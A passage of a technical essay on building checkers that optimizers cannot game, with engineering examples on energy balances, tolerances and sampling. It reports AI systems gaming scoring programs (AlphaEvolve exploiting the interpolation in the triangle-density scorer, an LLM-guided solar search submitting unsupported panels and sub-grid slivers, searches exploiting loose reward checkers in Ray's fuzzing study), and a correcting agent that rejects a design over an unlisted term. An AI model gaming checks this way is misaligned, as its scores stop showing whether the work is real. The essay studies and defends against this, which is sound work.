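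| Heat recovered, kW | Hot stream leaves at | Cold stream leaves at | Energy residual, kW | Entropy change, kW/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 °C | 80 °C | 0 | +0.0035 |
| 50 | 40 °C | 90 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 °C | 100 °C | 0 | −0.0053 |
| 90 | 0 °C | 130 °C | 0 | −0.032 |

A real exchanger could recover at most 50 kW. A 1% tolerance on the energy balance would add about 0.5 kW. Omitting the entropy test adds 40 kW, and the gain stops there only because the water would freeze.

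Adding the test closes the gap, but the new test needs its own tolerance, and the small numbers in the last column are misleading. Near the 50 kW limit, a tolerance of just 0.001 kW/K lets the optimizer gain another 2.2 kW, more than four times what it gains from the 1% energy tolerance.

### Between the sample points

An entropy test around the whole exchanger can also miss a violation inside it. Suppose a counterflow exchanger turns 1 kg/s of water at 40 °C into steam at 100 °C while cooling 6.64 kg/s of pressurized water from 150 to 60 °C. The energy balance closes at about 2,510 kW. The hot stream is warmer than the cold one at both ends, by 50 °C and 20 °C, and total entropy rises by about 0.12 kW/K, as the second law allows.

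But most of the heat goes into boiling the water. Warming it from 40 to 100 °C takes only 252 kW, which cools the much larger hot stream by 9 °C. So where the cold water starts to boil, at 100 °C, the hot stream next to it is at 69 °C. Heat would have to flow from the 69 °C stream to the 100 °C one. A checker that compares temperatures only at the two ends would accept the design.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, an AI search system, on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring programs. One cause was that some programs checked a condition only at discrete points when it had to hold everywhere.

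Their clearest example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. The question is how few triangles a large graph can contain when a given share of its pairs are joined. AlphaEvolve had to submit 100 graphs, each giving one point on a plot of triangle density against edge density. The scoring program connected these points with straight lines and rewarded a smaller area underneath.

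The true curve of minimum values was already known, and it bulges upward between certain points. A graph can avoid triangles if half of all pairs are joined, but at least 22.2% of all triples must form triangles if two thirds are joined. A straight line between those two points gives 13.3% for a graph with 60% of its pairs joined, but the proven minimum is 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible, which gave it a score better than the true optimum. The graphs could all be genuine, because the error was entirely in the lines between them.

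Georgiev and colleagues fixed this with a limit on how steeply the curve can rise. As edge density increases, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises by at most three times the increase. The new scoring program draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The area under these lines includes the area under the true curve, so leaving a wide space between points can only worsen the score. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

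The same idea works for a plant. If a quantity can change by at most L per metre, and the checker samples it every d metres, then between two samples it can't exceed the larger one by more than L·d/2. Suppose a reactor wall must stay below 500 °C, the checker samples its temperature every metre, and the temperature can't change by more than 30 °C per metre. Requiring less than 485 °C at each sample guarantees that the whole wall stays below 500 °C. However, this margin also rejects a sound design that reaches 490 °C at a sample point, and the guarantee fails if the temperature can change faster than assumed. Choosing the sample points at random would make them harder to design around, but wouldn't give this guarantee.

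Another remedy is to restrict what the optimizer can submit. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and got an impossibly high score. They write that they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width. A finite list of numbers describes such a function completely, so it can't vary between sample points in ways the check would miss.

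A test can be rigorous without losing much accuracy. One of the problems asks for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns. The researchers moved the solid in very small steps and counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2% below their estimate of 1.84. The method required careful programming because the standard geometry software was too slow and accumulated errors that were hard to control.

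### Checkerboards

Long before language models existed, engineers encountered approximations that fail for particular designs. In structural topology optimization, a program places a limited amount of material to make a structure as stiff as possible. It divides the available space into small squares and calculates the stiffness by the finite-element method. Many early results contained checkerboards, regions where solid and empty squares alternated.

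With the simplest square elements, the method connects neighbouring squares only at their corners, so two solid squares that touch at a corner share a joint that can carry a load. When a checkerboard sheet stretches uniformly in this model, the forces from the two solid squares cancel at every shared corner. Uniform stretching is therefore a valid solution, and the calculated stiffness is exactly half that of a solid sheet in every direction.

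A real sheet with half the material can be half as stiff in one direction if the material forms parallel bars, but it can't be half as stiff in all directions at once. A real checkerboard has almost no stiffness, because squares that meet at a point can't carry a load across that point. The optimization objective therefore favored a layout that would fall apart if built.

The program applied all the relevant laws of elasticity to the whole structure, using an approximation that is accurate when the layout changes gradually from square to square. The optimizer, however, produced layouts that changed as abruptly as possible. Engineers responded either by using more accurate elements, which improve the test, or by adding filters that average each square with its neighbours, which keep the optimizer from producing the pattern.

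In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues studied how many infinitely long cylinders can all touch one another. An optimizer might have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so the researchers required all the contacts to lie within a cube 100 units wide. A plant checker has a similar weakness when a property model is used outside its tested range, as happened in Schweidtmann's ammonia design.

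### Solar panels in mid-air

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) describe a search that exploited a missing law and then, after they closed that gap, an approximation that failed. They wanted solar structures that collect more energy than a flat panel covering the same area of roof. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, a flat panel catches only about a third of the direct sunlight because the sun is 20° above the horizon, but upright surfaces can face the sun. Bernardi and colleagues had proposed designs of this kind in 2012, including an open cube with panels on its floor and all four walls.

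The search used a system called Empirical Research Assistance, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program that lists the corners of triangular panels. A simulator scores each version by how much energy its panels would collect on 21 June. For every six minutes of daylight, the simulator draws lines from many points on each panel toward the sun and tests whether another panel is in the way. It then calculates how much light the panel absorbs and follows the reflected light for one bounce.

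The first search found designs about four times as efficient as the flat panel. Some of their panels hung unsupported about 10 m in the air, so light could pass underneath and reach other surfaces. The simulator calculated only optics, so designs incurred no penalty for lacking supports.

Antigravity, a coding agent made by Google, identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts with the panels that touch the ground, moves to every panel that shares a corner with one of them, and continues until it finds no more. If it hasn't reached every panel, the design receives a heavy penalty. This closes the gap for panels with no support but leaves a smaller one. The check doesn't calculate whether a joint could bear the load, so a large panel that rests on a single corner would apparently pass.

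The next search again produced very high scores, this time with slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator, which works at discrete intervals and with limited precision, failed to register such closely spaced panels as obstacles. Light passed through solid material, so several panels in a stack could collect the same sunlight. Brenner and colleagues also mention structures that avoided shadows by extending outside the permitted space. They penalized overlapping panels and enforced the coordinate limits.

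After these repairs, the searches found designs that the researchers consider valid. The table gives ratios because the paper's absolute outputs, reported in milliwatts for structures 20 m wide, can't be right.

| Design | Panel area allowed (flat panel = 1) | Daily energy (flat panel = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted sawtooth | 3 | 1.82 |
| High table | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, from the 2012 study | 5 | 2.24 |
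| South-facing cavity with a central wall | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2.29 |

The most useful result is probably the high table, which has a flat roof and two upright walls facing east and west. It collects 89% as much energy as the open cube with 40% less panel area. So the search still had something to find after the gaps were closed, although the simulation covers only direct sunlight on one day, and nobody reports having built the designs.

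A simple energy limit might have exposed the first exploit before anyone looked at a drawing. No structure can absorb more sunlight than enters the space it occupies. The search prompt allowed structures as tall as they were wide, so the limit is the sunlight that enters a cube. Based on a rough calculation with the paper's formulas, the direct sunlight entering that cube over the whole day is about 2.6 times what a flat panel on the same footprint absorbs. The valid designs stay below that limit.

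If the reported factor of four refers to daily energy, the lack of supports can't explain it, and the designs must also have extended beyond the cube or counted some of the light more than once. The connectivity check would then have removed the most visible fault but left another that the next search could exploit. An energy limit would also miss some exploits, such as one that raised a design from 2.2 to 2.3, which is still below the limit.

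### Fuzzing a checker before the search

Brenner and colleagues found the gaps by running the optimizer and inspecting its best designs. Programmers also look for faults by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many deliberately faulty inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applies fuzzing to checkers that reward language models during training, and argues for doing it before training starts.

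Ray studied checkers for answers to arithmetic problems, structured commands that call software tools, and short Python programs. For each, he wrote a checker with realistic faults and a stricter one for comparison. He then altered sample outputs, for example by adding a contradictory answer or changing a value in a command, and labelled each result correct or incorrect. He ran both checkers on every case. A wrong output that only the faulty checker accepts shows where that checker needs another test.

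Over ten runs with different random selections, the faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checkers accepted none. Ray also added the missing tests one at a time. For the commands, the results were:

| Test added | Wrong commands still accepted |
|---|---|
| None (only requires certain fields to be present) | 87% |
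| Name of the tool | 75% |
| Values of the arguments | 37% |
| No extra fields | 25% |
| No duplicate fields | 12% |
| Exact format | 0% |

For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced wrong acceptances from 83% to 23%. Adding a test for contradictory answers then removed none of the remaining wrong acceptances, but tightening the numerical tolerance removed them all. Fuzzing can therefore show whether the remaining errors come from a gap in coverage or a loose tolerance.

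A search needs very little feedback to find gaps this large. Ray ran a simple search over a fixed collection of possible outputs, where the only feedback was whether the checker accepted each one. The search found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 command trials, and within four attempts in every trial. In another experiment, a search that kept and altered high-scoring arithmetic answers reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers passed the strict checker.

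These percentages apply only to Ray's test cases. He put the faults in deliberately, and the strict checkers test for the same kinds of error, so their perfect results are unsurprising. When he tried an existing open-source program, math-verify, it accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten gave the right number in the text but not as a properly marked final answer, which some users might consider acceptable. A stricter alternative rejected all ten, but it could read only 76% of the outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify.

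An engineer could test a plant checker by taking a sound design and breaking one requirement at a time, while making sure the balances the checker already covers still close.

| Deliberate fault | Gap it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Move 10 t/day from the by-product to the product | No test of what the reactor can make |
| Let a cold stream leave an exchanger hotter than the hot stream entered | No entropy or temperature test |
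| Put a hot spot halfway between two sample points | Too few sample points |
| Raise the pressure above a property model's tested range | No test of the model's validity |
| Make a part thinner than the simulator's grid | A calculation that can't resolve the part |

The test set should also include sound but unusual designs, so that the engineer can count false rejections. It should include faults that no existing rule targets as well. Each of Schweidtmann's 19 planted faults had a rule written to detect it, so the test showed that the rules worked but not that they covered every possible fault.

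Fuzzing finds only the kinds of fault that someone thinks to generate, but a search can find others. In one of Ray's experiments, the search kept the cases that fooled the faulty checker and altered them further. After one round, all the cases it produced were exploits, up from 51% of arithmetic answers, 89% of commands and 53% of programs. For a plant, the engineer could run an optimizer that searches the designs the ordinary checker accepts for the largest violation, as measured by a slower and more accurate simulator.

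### Does patching end?

Patching a particular gap can stop once there is a proof that nothing can get through it. The repaired scoring program for the triangle problem uses a bound that holds between all the sample points, and AlphaEvolve's results then approached a curve that mathematicians had already proved optimal. An engineer who knows the limit on how fast a temperature can change could get a similar guarantee.

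Without a proof, removing most of the exploits may only delay the optimizer slightly. The fifth of the six versions in Ray's sequence of command checkers still accepted 12% of wrong commands. A search that tried wrong commands at random would have a 99% chance of finding an exploit within 35 attempts, and AI-driven searches often make hundreds or thousands. A patch can also introduce a new approximation, as the connectivity check did when it treated a shared corner as adequate support.

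People also tend to patch the exploits they notice, so inspecting suspiciously good results removes the large ones first and may leave the small ones in place. A score four times that of a flat panel attracts attention, but an exploit worth 3% looks like ordinary progress. The best valid solar design beats the open cube by 2.9%. That design isn't necessarily an exploit, but Brenner and colleagues don't give an error estimate for the simulator that would rule out a numerical artefact of that size.

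The latest search found no exploit, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The solar searches with area limits of 3 and 5 each covered about 200 candidates, and a longer search or a better model might find something new. If 100 independent searches find no exploit, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that someone would recognize an exploit, which requires a more accurate simulation of each winner, a second checker that doesn't share the first one's gaps, or a physical test.

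The record of exploits found so far is more informative. If each new kind takes about ten times as many candidates to find as the last, patching is probably working. If the number stays the same, the supply isn't running out. The record can also be used to estimate the chance that the next exploit has a cause engineers haven't seen, using a method called the Good–Turing estimate. If engineers have sorted 40 independently found exploits by cause, and six of the causes appear only once, that chance is about 6/40, or 15%. The estimate applies only to the same optimizer and the same kinds of design. A stronger language model, or permission to use a new material, can open gaps that the old record doesn't cover.

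## Setting the tolerance: rejected novelty against accepted violations

Every test that an engineer adds to close a gap needs its own limit, and a limit that rejects small violations also rejects some sound proposals. How many it rejects depends on the size of the sound proposals' residuals. Suppose their standard deviation, σ, is 0.5 t/day in the plant, as in the example of Page's test. The checker's tolerance of 1 t/day is then 2σ. If the residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, a limit of 1σ rejects 31.7% of sound proposals, 2σ rejects 4.6% and 3σ rejects 0.27%.

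A checker with many balances rejects far more sound proposals than a checker with one, because a proposal has to pass all of them. With 20 independent balances and a limit of 2σ, a sound proposal passes with probability 0.9545²⁰, or about 0.39, so the checker rejects about 61% of sound proposals.

Unusual proposals fare worse. The table assumes that their residuals have twice the standard deviation, while the limit stays the same.

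| Limit | Ordinary, 1 balance | Ordinary, 20 balances | Unusual, 1 balance | Unusual, 20 balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ (0.5 t/day) | 31.7% | over 99.9% | 61.7% | over 99.9% |
| 2σ (1 t/day) | 4.6% | 61% | 31.7% | over 99.9% |
| 3σ (1.5 t/day) | 0.27% | 5% | 13.4% | 94% |
| 4σ (2 t/day) | 0.006% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 61% |
| 6σ (3 t/day) | almost none | almost none | 0.27% | 5% |

An engineer who tests the 20-balance checker on familiar designs might choose a tolerance of 3σ, because it rejects only one sound design in twenty. Those tests would not show that the same tolerance rejects 94% of sound but unusual designs.

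These figures for 20 balances are upper limits. One unfinished recycle calculation often disturbs several balances at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer proposals. For normally distributed errors, Šidák's inequality guarantees that correlation can't raise the total rejection rate above the rate for independent errors. Tamhane and Mah use this inequality to set their thresholds. To reject at most 5% of sound proposals over 20 balances, each balance may reject 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.26%, which sets its tolerance at 3.02σ.

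### What a looser limit lets in

Suppose the engineer relaxes the plant's limit from 1 to 1.5 t/day. If residuals arise only by chance, another 4.3% of ordinary proposals pass. The average size of an accepted residual rises from 0.36 to 0.40 t/day, and positive and negative residuals still cancel out over many plans. If an optimizer instead pushes its plans to the profitable end of the allowed range, the residual of nearly every accepted plan rises from +1 to +1.5 t/day, and each plan includes another $500 a day of product that doesn't exist.

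Factories have long balanced two similar mistakes when they inspect goods. JCGM (2012), an international guide to inspection with imperfect instruments, calculates both from the same ingredients:

bad items accepted = ∫ g(y)·A(y) dy, over all values y outside the specification,

good items rejected = ∫ g(y)·[1 − A(y)] dy, over all values y inside it.

Here g(y) describes how often the factory makes an item with true value y, and A(y) is the chance that the inspection accepts it.

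In one of the guide's examples, a machine makes resistors that should measure between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms, and 10% of them don't. The inspectors use a meter with a standard error of 0.04 ohms, so they accept only readings between 1,499.82 and 1,500.18. Out of 100 resistors, they accept 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and reject 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. Inspection reduces the share of bad resistors shipped from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good.

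The calculation treats g as fixed, which is reasonable for a machine that doesn't respond to the inspection. But an optimizer that learns from rejections changes g whenever the engineer changes the limits. If a machine made every resistor at 1,500.21 ohms, just outside the specification, about 23% would pass the same inspection, and all of those would be bad. An optimizer with a reason to use up the tolerance makes items close to the limits, where JCGM notes that wrong decisions are more likely.

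### The cheapest limit

Suppose a share q of the proposals comes from an optimizer that always reaches the profitable edge of the tolerance ε, and the rest are sound. Rejecting a sound proposal costs c, and each t/day of accepted violation costs h. The expected cost per proposal is

C(ε) = (1 − q)·c·2[1 − Φ(ε/σ)] + q·h·ε,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Widening the tolerance shrinks the cost of false rejections (the first term) and raises the cost of missed exploits (the second). The total is lowest where

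φ(ε/σ) = q·h·σ / [2(1 − q)·c],

with φ the height of the standard bell curve.

In an invented example, one proposal in ten comes from the optimizer, and a false rejection wastes $20,000 of design work. If plant staff take 30 days to notice that the plant is selling less product than planned, each t/day of violation costs 30 × $1,000, or $30,000.

| Tolerance, t/day | Cost of false rejections | Cost of accepted violations | Total per proposal |
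|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5,710 | $1,500 | $7,210 |
| 1.0 | $820 | $3,000 | $3,820 |
| 1.06 (cheapest) | $600 | $3,190 | $3,790 |
| 1.5 | $50 | $4,500 | $4,550 |
| 2.0 | almost 0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The running example's tolerance of 1 t/day is therefore close to the best for these costs. But the best tolerance depends heavily on how many of the proposals come from the optimizer. If half of them do, it is 0.18 t/day, which rejects nearly three quarters of the sound proposals. Once the optimizer's share exceeds about 52%, the right-hand side of the condition is higher than the bell curve's peak. No tolerance then does better than rejecting every proposal, so a single limit is unsuitable.

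The shared limit of 1.06 t/day also works badly for unusual designs. If their residuals have a standard deviation of 1 t/day, it rejects 29% of the sound ones. With the same error weights, the best tolerance for these designs is 1.77 t/day. If losing a sound unusual design is weighted ten times as heavily, because it might have led to a better process, the best tolerance rises to 2.78 t/day.

A simple improvement is to set separate tolerances for positive and negative residuals. In this plant, only a positive residual adds product for sale, so the checker could tolerate a much larger negative one. Limiting only positive residuals lowers the minimum expected cost to about $3,350, at a limit of 0.88 t/day. The proposal with a residual of −1.3 t/day, whose recycle calculation stopped early, would then pass. This works only while the engineer knows which direction increases profit, and a disposal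 fee for the by-product could reverse that direction.

### When the residual is the discovery

The formula counts a false rejection as the loss of one design, but the residual can be more valuable than the design. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh weighed nitrogen in a glass globe. He removed the oxygen from air in two ways, with hot copper and with ammonia, and the nitrogen from the ammonia method was lighter by one part in a thousand. Rayleigh calculated that leftover oxygen could explain the difference only if it made up about 1% of the heavier gas, and he could detect none.

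Rayleigh then tried to make the discrepancy larger. In *Argon*, an 1895 lecture, he advised his audience to "magnify a small discrepancy with a view to finding out the explanation". About a seventh of the lighter nitrogen had come from the ammonia and the rest from the air. When he used pure oxygen instead of air, all of the nitrogen came from the ammonia, and the discrepancy grew about fivefold. After he included nitrogen from several other chemicals, the averages were 2.2990 g for chemical nitrogen and 2.3102 g for nitrogen from the air.

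Rayleigh found that nitrogen made from chemical compounds was about 0.5% less dense than nitrogen taken from air, a difference roughly 17 times the standard deviation of his five chemical results. He guarded against hydrogen, which would have made the chemical gas too light. He also stored the chemical gas for eight months to test whether some of its molecules had split into atoms, but its density didn't change. He and William Ramsay then removed the nitrogen from atmospheric samples and found a heavier gas, argon, which made up about 1% of what chemists had called nitrogen.

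A checker with a 1% tolerance would have accepted Rayleigh's discrepancy, and one with a 0.1% tolerance would have rejected his data, but neither result would have led to argon. The important evidence was that the discrepancy was large compared with the scatter of his measurements and grew when he changed the experiment to enlarge it. BioSTEAM's nitrogen liquefier had an imbalance of almost the same size, about half a percent, and its recycle calculation was unfinished. Tighter convergence should shrink an error of that kind, so trying to shrink or enlarge a residual is a good way to find its cause.

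The residual in beta decay was much larger. In this decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron. The nucleus starts and ends with definite energies, so each electron should carry away the same amount, yet the electrons emerge with a wide range of energies. Some physicists thought that the electrons all started with the same energy and lost part of it on the way out. C. D. Ellis and William Wooster tested this by absorbing the radiation in a thick-walled calorimeter, which would have captured the lost part too. As Brown recounts in *The idea of the neutrino*, the heat per decay matched the electrons' average energy, not their maximum, so the rest of the energy was missing.

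Niels Bohr was willing to accept that energy is conserved only on average. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen neutral particle carries away the missing energy. He regarded the upper end of the electrons' energy range as the deciding test. If the particle existed, an electron could have less than the full energy but never more, so the range should stop sharply, whereas Bohr's view suggested a tail that thins out without end. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott argued that the range did stop sharply, at the energy difference between the two nuclei. According to Brown, Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, which includes Pauli's particle under the name "neutrino", eventually led Bohr to withdraw his doubts about conservation. Physicists first observed the capture of a neutrino about two decades later.

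In both cases the conservation law was right, but the list of inputs and outputs was incomplete. When a balance leaves a residual, engineers should therefore look for an unlisted stream before questioning the law. Missing mass or energy suggests an unlisted output, while a surplus requires an unlisted input. The plan with 0.8 t/day too much product would need 0.8 t/day of extra feed, and an engineer can quickly check whether the plant has it.

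These are two famous successes, but most imbalances in a plant have more ordinary causes. When no meter seems to be at fault, Tamhane and Mah attribute an imbalance to a leak, a deposit or an incorrectly written balance. A simulation is also unlikely to discover a new gas, because it contains only the substances that someone put into it. Discoveries like Rayleigh's are plausible only when a proposal uses measurements, for instance from a pilot plant. For those proposals, a checker can block construction and still send the residual to someone who will investigate it.

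An incomplete list can cause false rejections even when a check computes no residual. *CEPROAGENTS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that design chemical processes. One agent proposed a "Membrane Separator", and a correcting agent rejected it because the term wasn't on the approved equipment list. The system substituted a standard gas–liquid separator. The substitute may have suited the process better, but the correcting agent objected to the term and would have rejected a better design for the same reason. Widening a tolerance would not prevent this kind of rejection. The correcting agent helped overall, raising the share of fully correct designs from 47% to 63% with the best model, and the paper counts this replacement among its successes.

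### Charging for residuals

Instead of rejecting a proposal, a checker can lower its score in proportion to its residual:

adjusted score = score − p·|r|,

where r is the residual and p is the charge per tonne. A charge above the shadow price, such as $1,500 a tonne in the running example, removes the incentive to add to the violation.

The penalty also applies to sound proposals. If their residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 t/day, they average 0.4 t/day in size, which adds a penalty of $600 a day. Unusual designs have residuals twice as large and a penalty of $1,200 a day, so they have to be about $600 a day better than ordinary ones to rank equally. This is still less severe than a limit of 1 t/day, which rejects 32% of unusual designs regardless of how good they are.

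The charge could instead follow the sign of the residual, so that a plan with too much product is charged $1,000 a tonne and a plan with too little is credited the same amount. Honest errors would then cost nothing on average. But this works only if the price exactly equals the shadow price. At $800 a tonne, the optimizer gains $200 by inventing a tonne, and at $1,200 it gains $200 by making a tonne disappear. Charging for the absolute size of the residual is safer, because any price above the shadow price works.

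Each balance also needs its own charge for violations. In the refinery problem, the shadow prices were 9 and 21 for the mass balances and 500 for sulfur. A uniform charge of 25 would remove the incentive to violate the mass balances but leave 95% of the incentive on sulfur. Charges also fail when a small violation brings a large fixed gain. For example, if 0.8 t/day of invented product wins a contract that requires lots of at least 71 t/day and is worth $71,000 a day, a charge of $1,500 a tonne removes only $1,200 a day of that gain.

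### Limits that depend on the data

Fixed limits reject unusual designs more often partly because engineers know less about the materials involved. The checker could set each limit at twice the uncertainty of the property data. A mixture with well-measured properties would get a limit of 1 t/day, and a poorly measured one 2 t/day. The checker would reject 4.6% of sound proposals in either case.

This rewards the optimizer for choosing poorly known materials. Switching from a well-measured mixture to an uncertain one would add another $1,000 a day in nonexistent product, even if the uncertain mixture had no real advantage. An engineer can remove that incentive by allowing the wider limit only for proposals that also go to a further check.

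In JCGM's calculations, a more accurate measurement reduces both kinds of mistake, while tightening the limits reduces one and increases the other. In one case, the full width of the specification is eight times the instrument's standard error. An instrument five times as accurate lowers the share of bad items accepted from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the share of good items rejected from 1.5% to 0.07%. For a plant, the equivalent would be to measure the properties of the uncertain mixture, or to make the recycle calculation converge more closely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the measurement costs.

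### A middle band

Uncertain data can justify either a stricter or a more lenient limit, depending on which mistake is worse. JCGM describes police who measure speed with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only at about 107 km/h or more. A factory that wants to be sure its products meet the specification instead sets its acceptance limits inside the specification.

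A checker can use both limits, accepting small residuals automatically, rejecting very large ones, and sending those in between to an expert or an experiment. In another of the guide's examples, a food safety laboratory does something similar when it tests samples from farm animals for the steroid nandrolone, with a threshold of 2.00 µg/L. Because of measurement error, it treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 µg/L or above, and then sends it for a separate confirmation test.

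For the plant, suppose the checker accepts residuals up to 0.5 t/day, rejects those above 2 t/day, and refers the rest.

| Sound proposals | Accepted automatically | Referred to an expert | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 32% | 0.006% |
| Unusual | 38% | 57% | 4.6% |

If the expert always recognizes an exploit, the optimizer scores best by staying at +0.5 t/day, which halves its gain. With the earlier costs and $1,000 per review, the expected cost per proposal is about $1,790, less than half that of the best single limit. A real expert will make some mistakes, so the actual saving would be smaller.

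The shortage of experts limits this approach, since AI agents can already draft designs faster than people can check them. With 20 balances, referring every proposal that exceeds 1σ on any of them would send the expert almost every proposal. Starting the band at 3σ reduces referrals to about 5% of ordinary designs, but most unusual ones still need a review. Reviewing unusual designs is arguably the best use of the expert's time, but the optimizer could then use up to 1.5 t/day of imbalance on each balance without review. The optimizer can also learn where to stop if the boundary is fixed, which is one reason to consider random limits.

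### Exact recheck

The methods so far tolerate the residual, charge for it or refer it to someone. An exact recheck removes it, much as researchers shrank overlapping circles before claiming a packing record. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold the specified inputs, such as the feed, at their stated values.
2. Correct the other figures until the balance holds exactly, or to a far tighter tolerance.
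3. Calculate the score again.
4. Keep the proposal only if it still beats its rivals.

The simplest correction is a version of data reconciliation. For balances written as Cy = d, where y lists the proposal's figures, the weighted least-squares solution that Tamhane and Mah give is

corrected y = y − ΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹(Cy − d).

The matrix Σ contains the variances of the figures and so determines which ones change most. Giving the feed a variance of zero holds it at 100 t/day. If the other two figures each have a standard error of 1%, the product in the running example absorbs 85% of the 0.8 t/day residual and the by-product 15%. The corrected plan lists 70.32 t/day of product and 29.68 t/day of by-product.

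If the true by-product is 29.8 t/day, this plan still includes 0.12 t/day of product that doesn't exist, worth $120 a day. A stricter rule applies the correction that lowers the score most, which here means subtracting the full 0.8 t/day from the product. Listed sales then fall from $71,000 to $70,200 a day. If the best alternative that conserves mass earns $70,000, the plan still ranks first, and its real advantage is $200. If that alternative earns $70,500, the plan ranked first only because of its imbalance.

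The same rule lets the checker accept the proposal with a residual of −1.3 t/day. The missing material could be product or by-product, and the least favourable assumption is that all of it is by-product. The plan then lists 66 t/day of product and 34 t/day of by-product, its balance closes, and it is compared with other plans on uninflated sales of $66,000. So a checker that follows up with an exact recheck can use a wide tolerance at the first stage. The wide tolerance keeps more unusual designs, and the correction removes what an optimizer could gain from the extra slack in that balance.

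An engineer also doesn't need to recheck every proposal. Under the strict rule, a correction never raises a score, so the engineer can recheck plans from the top of the ranking and stop when the next plan's listed score is below the best corrected score. This also works for the contract that requires 71 t/day, because the corrected plan no longer qualifies for it.

One weakness is that more than one correction may fit. The +0.8 t/day could come from a product figure that is too high, or from a by-product figure that should have been 29.0 t/day. If the reactor really makes 71 t/day of product and 29 t/day of by-product, the plan is sound and the strict rule understates its sales by $800 a day. A total mass balance can't show which figure is wrong. Tamhane and Mah show that when four streams meet at a unit and the only equation is total mass, their test for faulty readings gives all four streams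 the same value. More balances may help, but the best remedy is to run the simulation again from the operating conditions, with tighter convergence, and see which figure changes.

A correction can satisfy the balances even when its numbers are physically impossible. In their analysis of an ammonia plant, Tamhane and Mah suspected one of two hydrogen readings. Discarding either reading and recalculating it from the others gave the same test results, all acceptable. In one case, the recalculated hydrogen feed was a plausible 98 mol/s, compared with a reading of 89. In the other, the hydrogen flows in five streams were negative. An exact recheck must therefore also check that the corrected figures are within physical bounds.

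A wrong property model is harder to catch because a more precise calculation with the same model reproduces the error, so rechecking the result requires a better model or a measurement. For example, tighter convergence would not have corrected BioSTEAM's simplest nitrogen simulation, because its mass balance already closed.

If the checker lacks a law altogether, an exact recheck may not correct anything. For example, the plan that replaced all of its by-product with an isomer for sale keeps its full $29,800 a day after the recheck.

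Correcting measured data can also destroy evidence. If Rayleigh had assumed that both gases were pure nitrogen and reconciled their weights, he would have obtained a single value between 2.2990 and 2.3102 g and lost the discrepancy that pointed to argon. A checker that corrects proposals should store the original residuals with the corrected figures so that someone can still investigate what caused the residuals.

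## Randomizing the checks

An optimizer can learn where a fixed limit lies and stop just inside it. It can also place a violation between fixed sample points. An engineer can make both harder by randomizing part of the check after each proposal arrives. Four parts of a check can be randomized.

| What is random | Weakness it addresses | What an optimizer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The points tested | Violations placed between known points | Make the violation very small |
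| The laws tested | Laws that the checker always skips to save time | Violate one law and submit many plans |
| The limit | Residuals just inside a known limit | Resubmit until the draw is generous |
| Which proposals get a full audit | Exploits that only an expensive check can find | Submit many plans, most of which escape the audit |

### Random points

If a violation occupies a fraction q of the design, a point drawn uniformly at random misses it with probability 1 − q. The probability that k independent points all miss it is

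(1 − q)ᵏ.

A check at 300 random points misses a violation that covers 1% of the design about 5% of the time, but it misses one that covers 0.01% about 97% of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 5% takes about 3/q points, where q is the fraction of the design that the violation covers, so the smaller violation requires about 30,000 points.

An optimizer therefore does better with small violations. If the gain is proportional to q, the expected gain is proportional to q(1 − q)ᵏ, which is highest at q = 1/(k + 1). For 300 points, that is about 0.33% of the design, and a violation of that size escapes detection 37% of the time. Sampling works fairly well in this case, because the optimizer's expected gain is only what it would get with no checks from violating the law over 0.12% of the design.

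Uniform sampling usually misses thin slivers, which can add a lot to the score however small their area. A sliver less than a millimetre wide, like those in the solar search, covers less than 0.005% of a footprint 20 m across, so 300 random points would miss it more than 98% of the time.

Targeted sampling puts the points where a violation would matter. One method is to draw at least one point on every part, so that even a tiny sliver is tested. Another is to draw points in proportion to each region's contribution to the score, much as financial auditors sample accounts in proportion to the money in them. The formula then applies to the violation's share of the score, whatever its shape. If a sliver covers 0.01% of the area but provides 5% of the score, 100 points drawn this way will all miss it only 0.6% of the time.

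This second method works only if the engineer can divide the score among regions and the gain appears where the violation is. A hot spot on a reactor wall might let the whole reactor run faster, so the gain would appear in the product flow rather than at the wall. The engineer could instead concentrate points where the wall temperature is high or changes quickly. Some points should still be sampled uniformly, because an optimizer that learns the targeting rule can move the violation to places with few points.

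Spreading the points evenly also helps. If the engineer divides a wall into 300 equal strips and draws one random point in each, the check is certain to find a continuous violation that covers 1% of the wall's length, because the violation contains at least two whole strips. The check still usually misses a violation that covers 0.01%.

### Random laws and random audits

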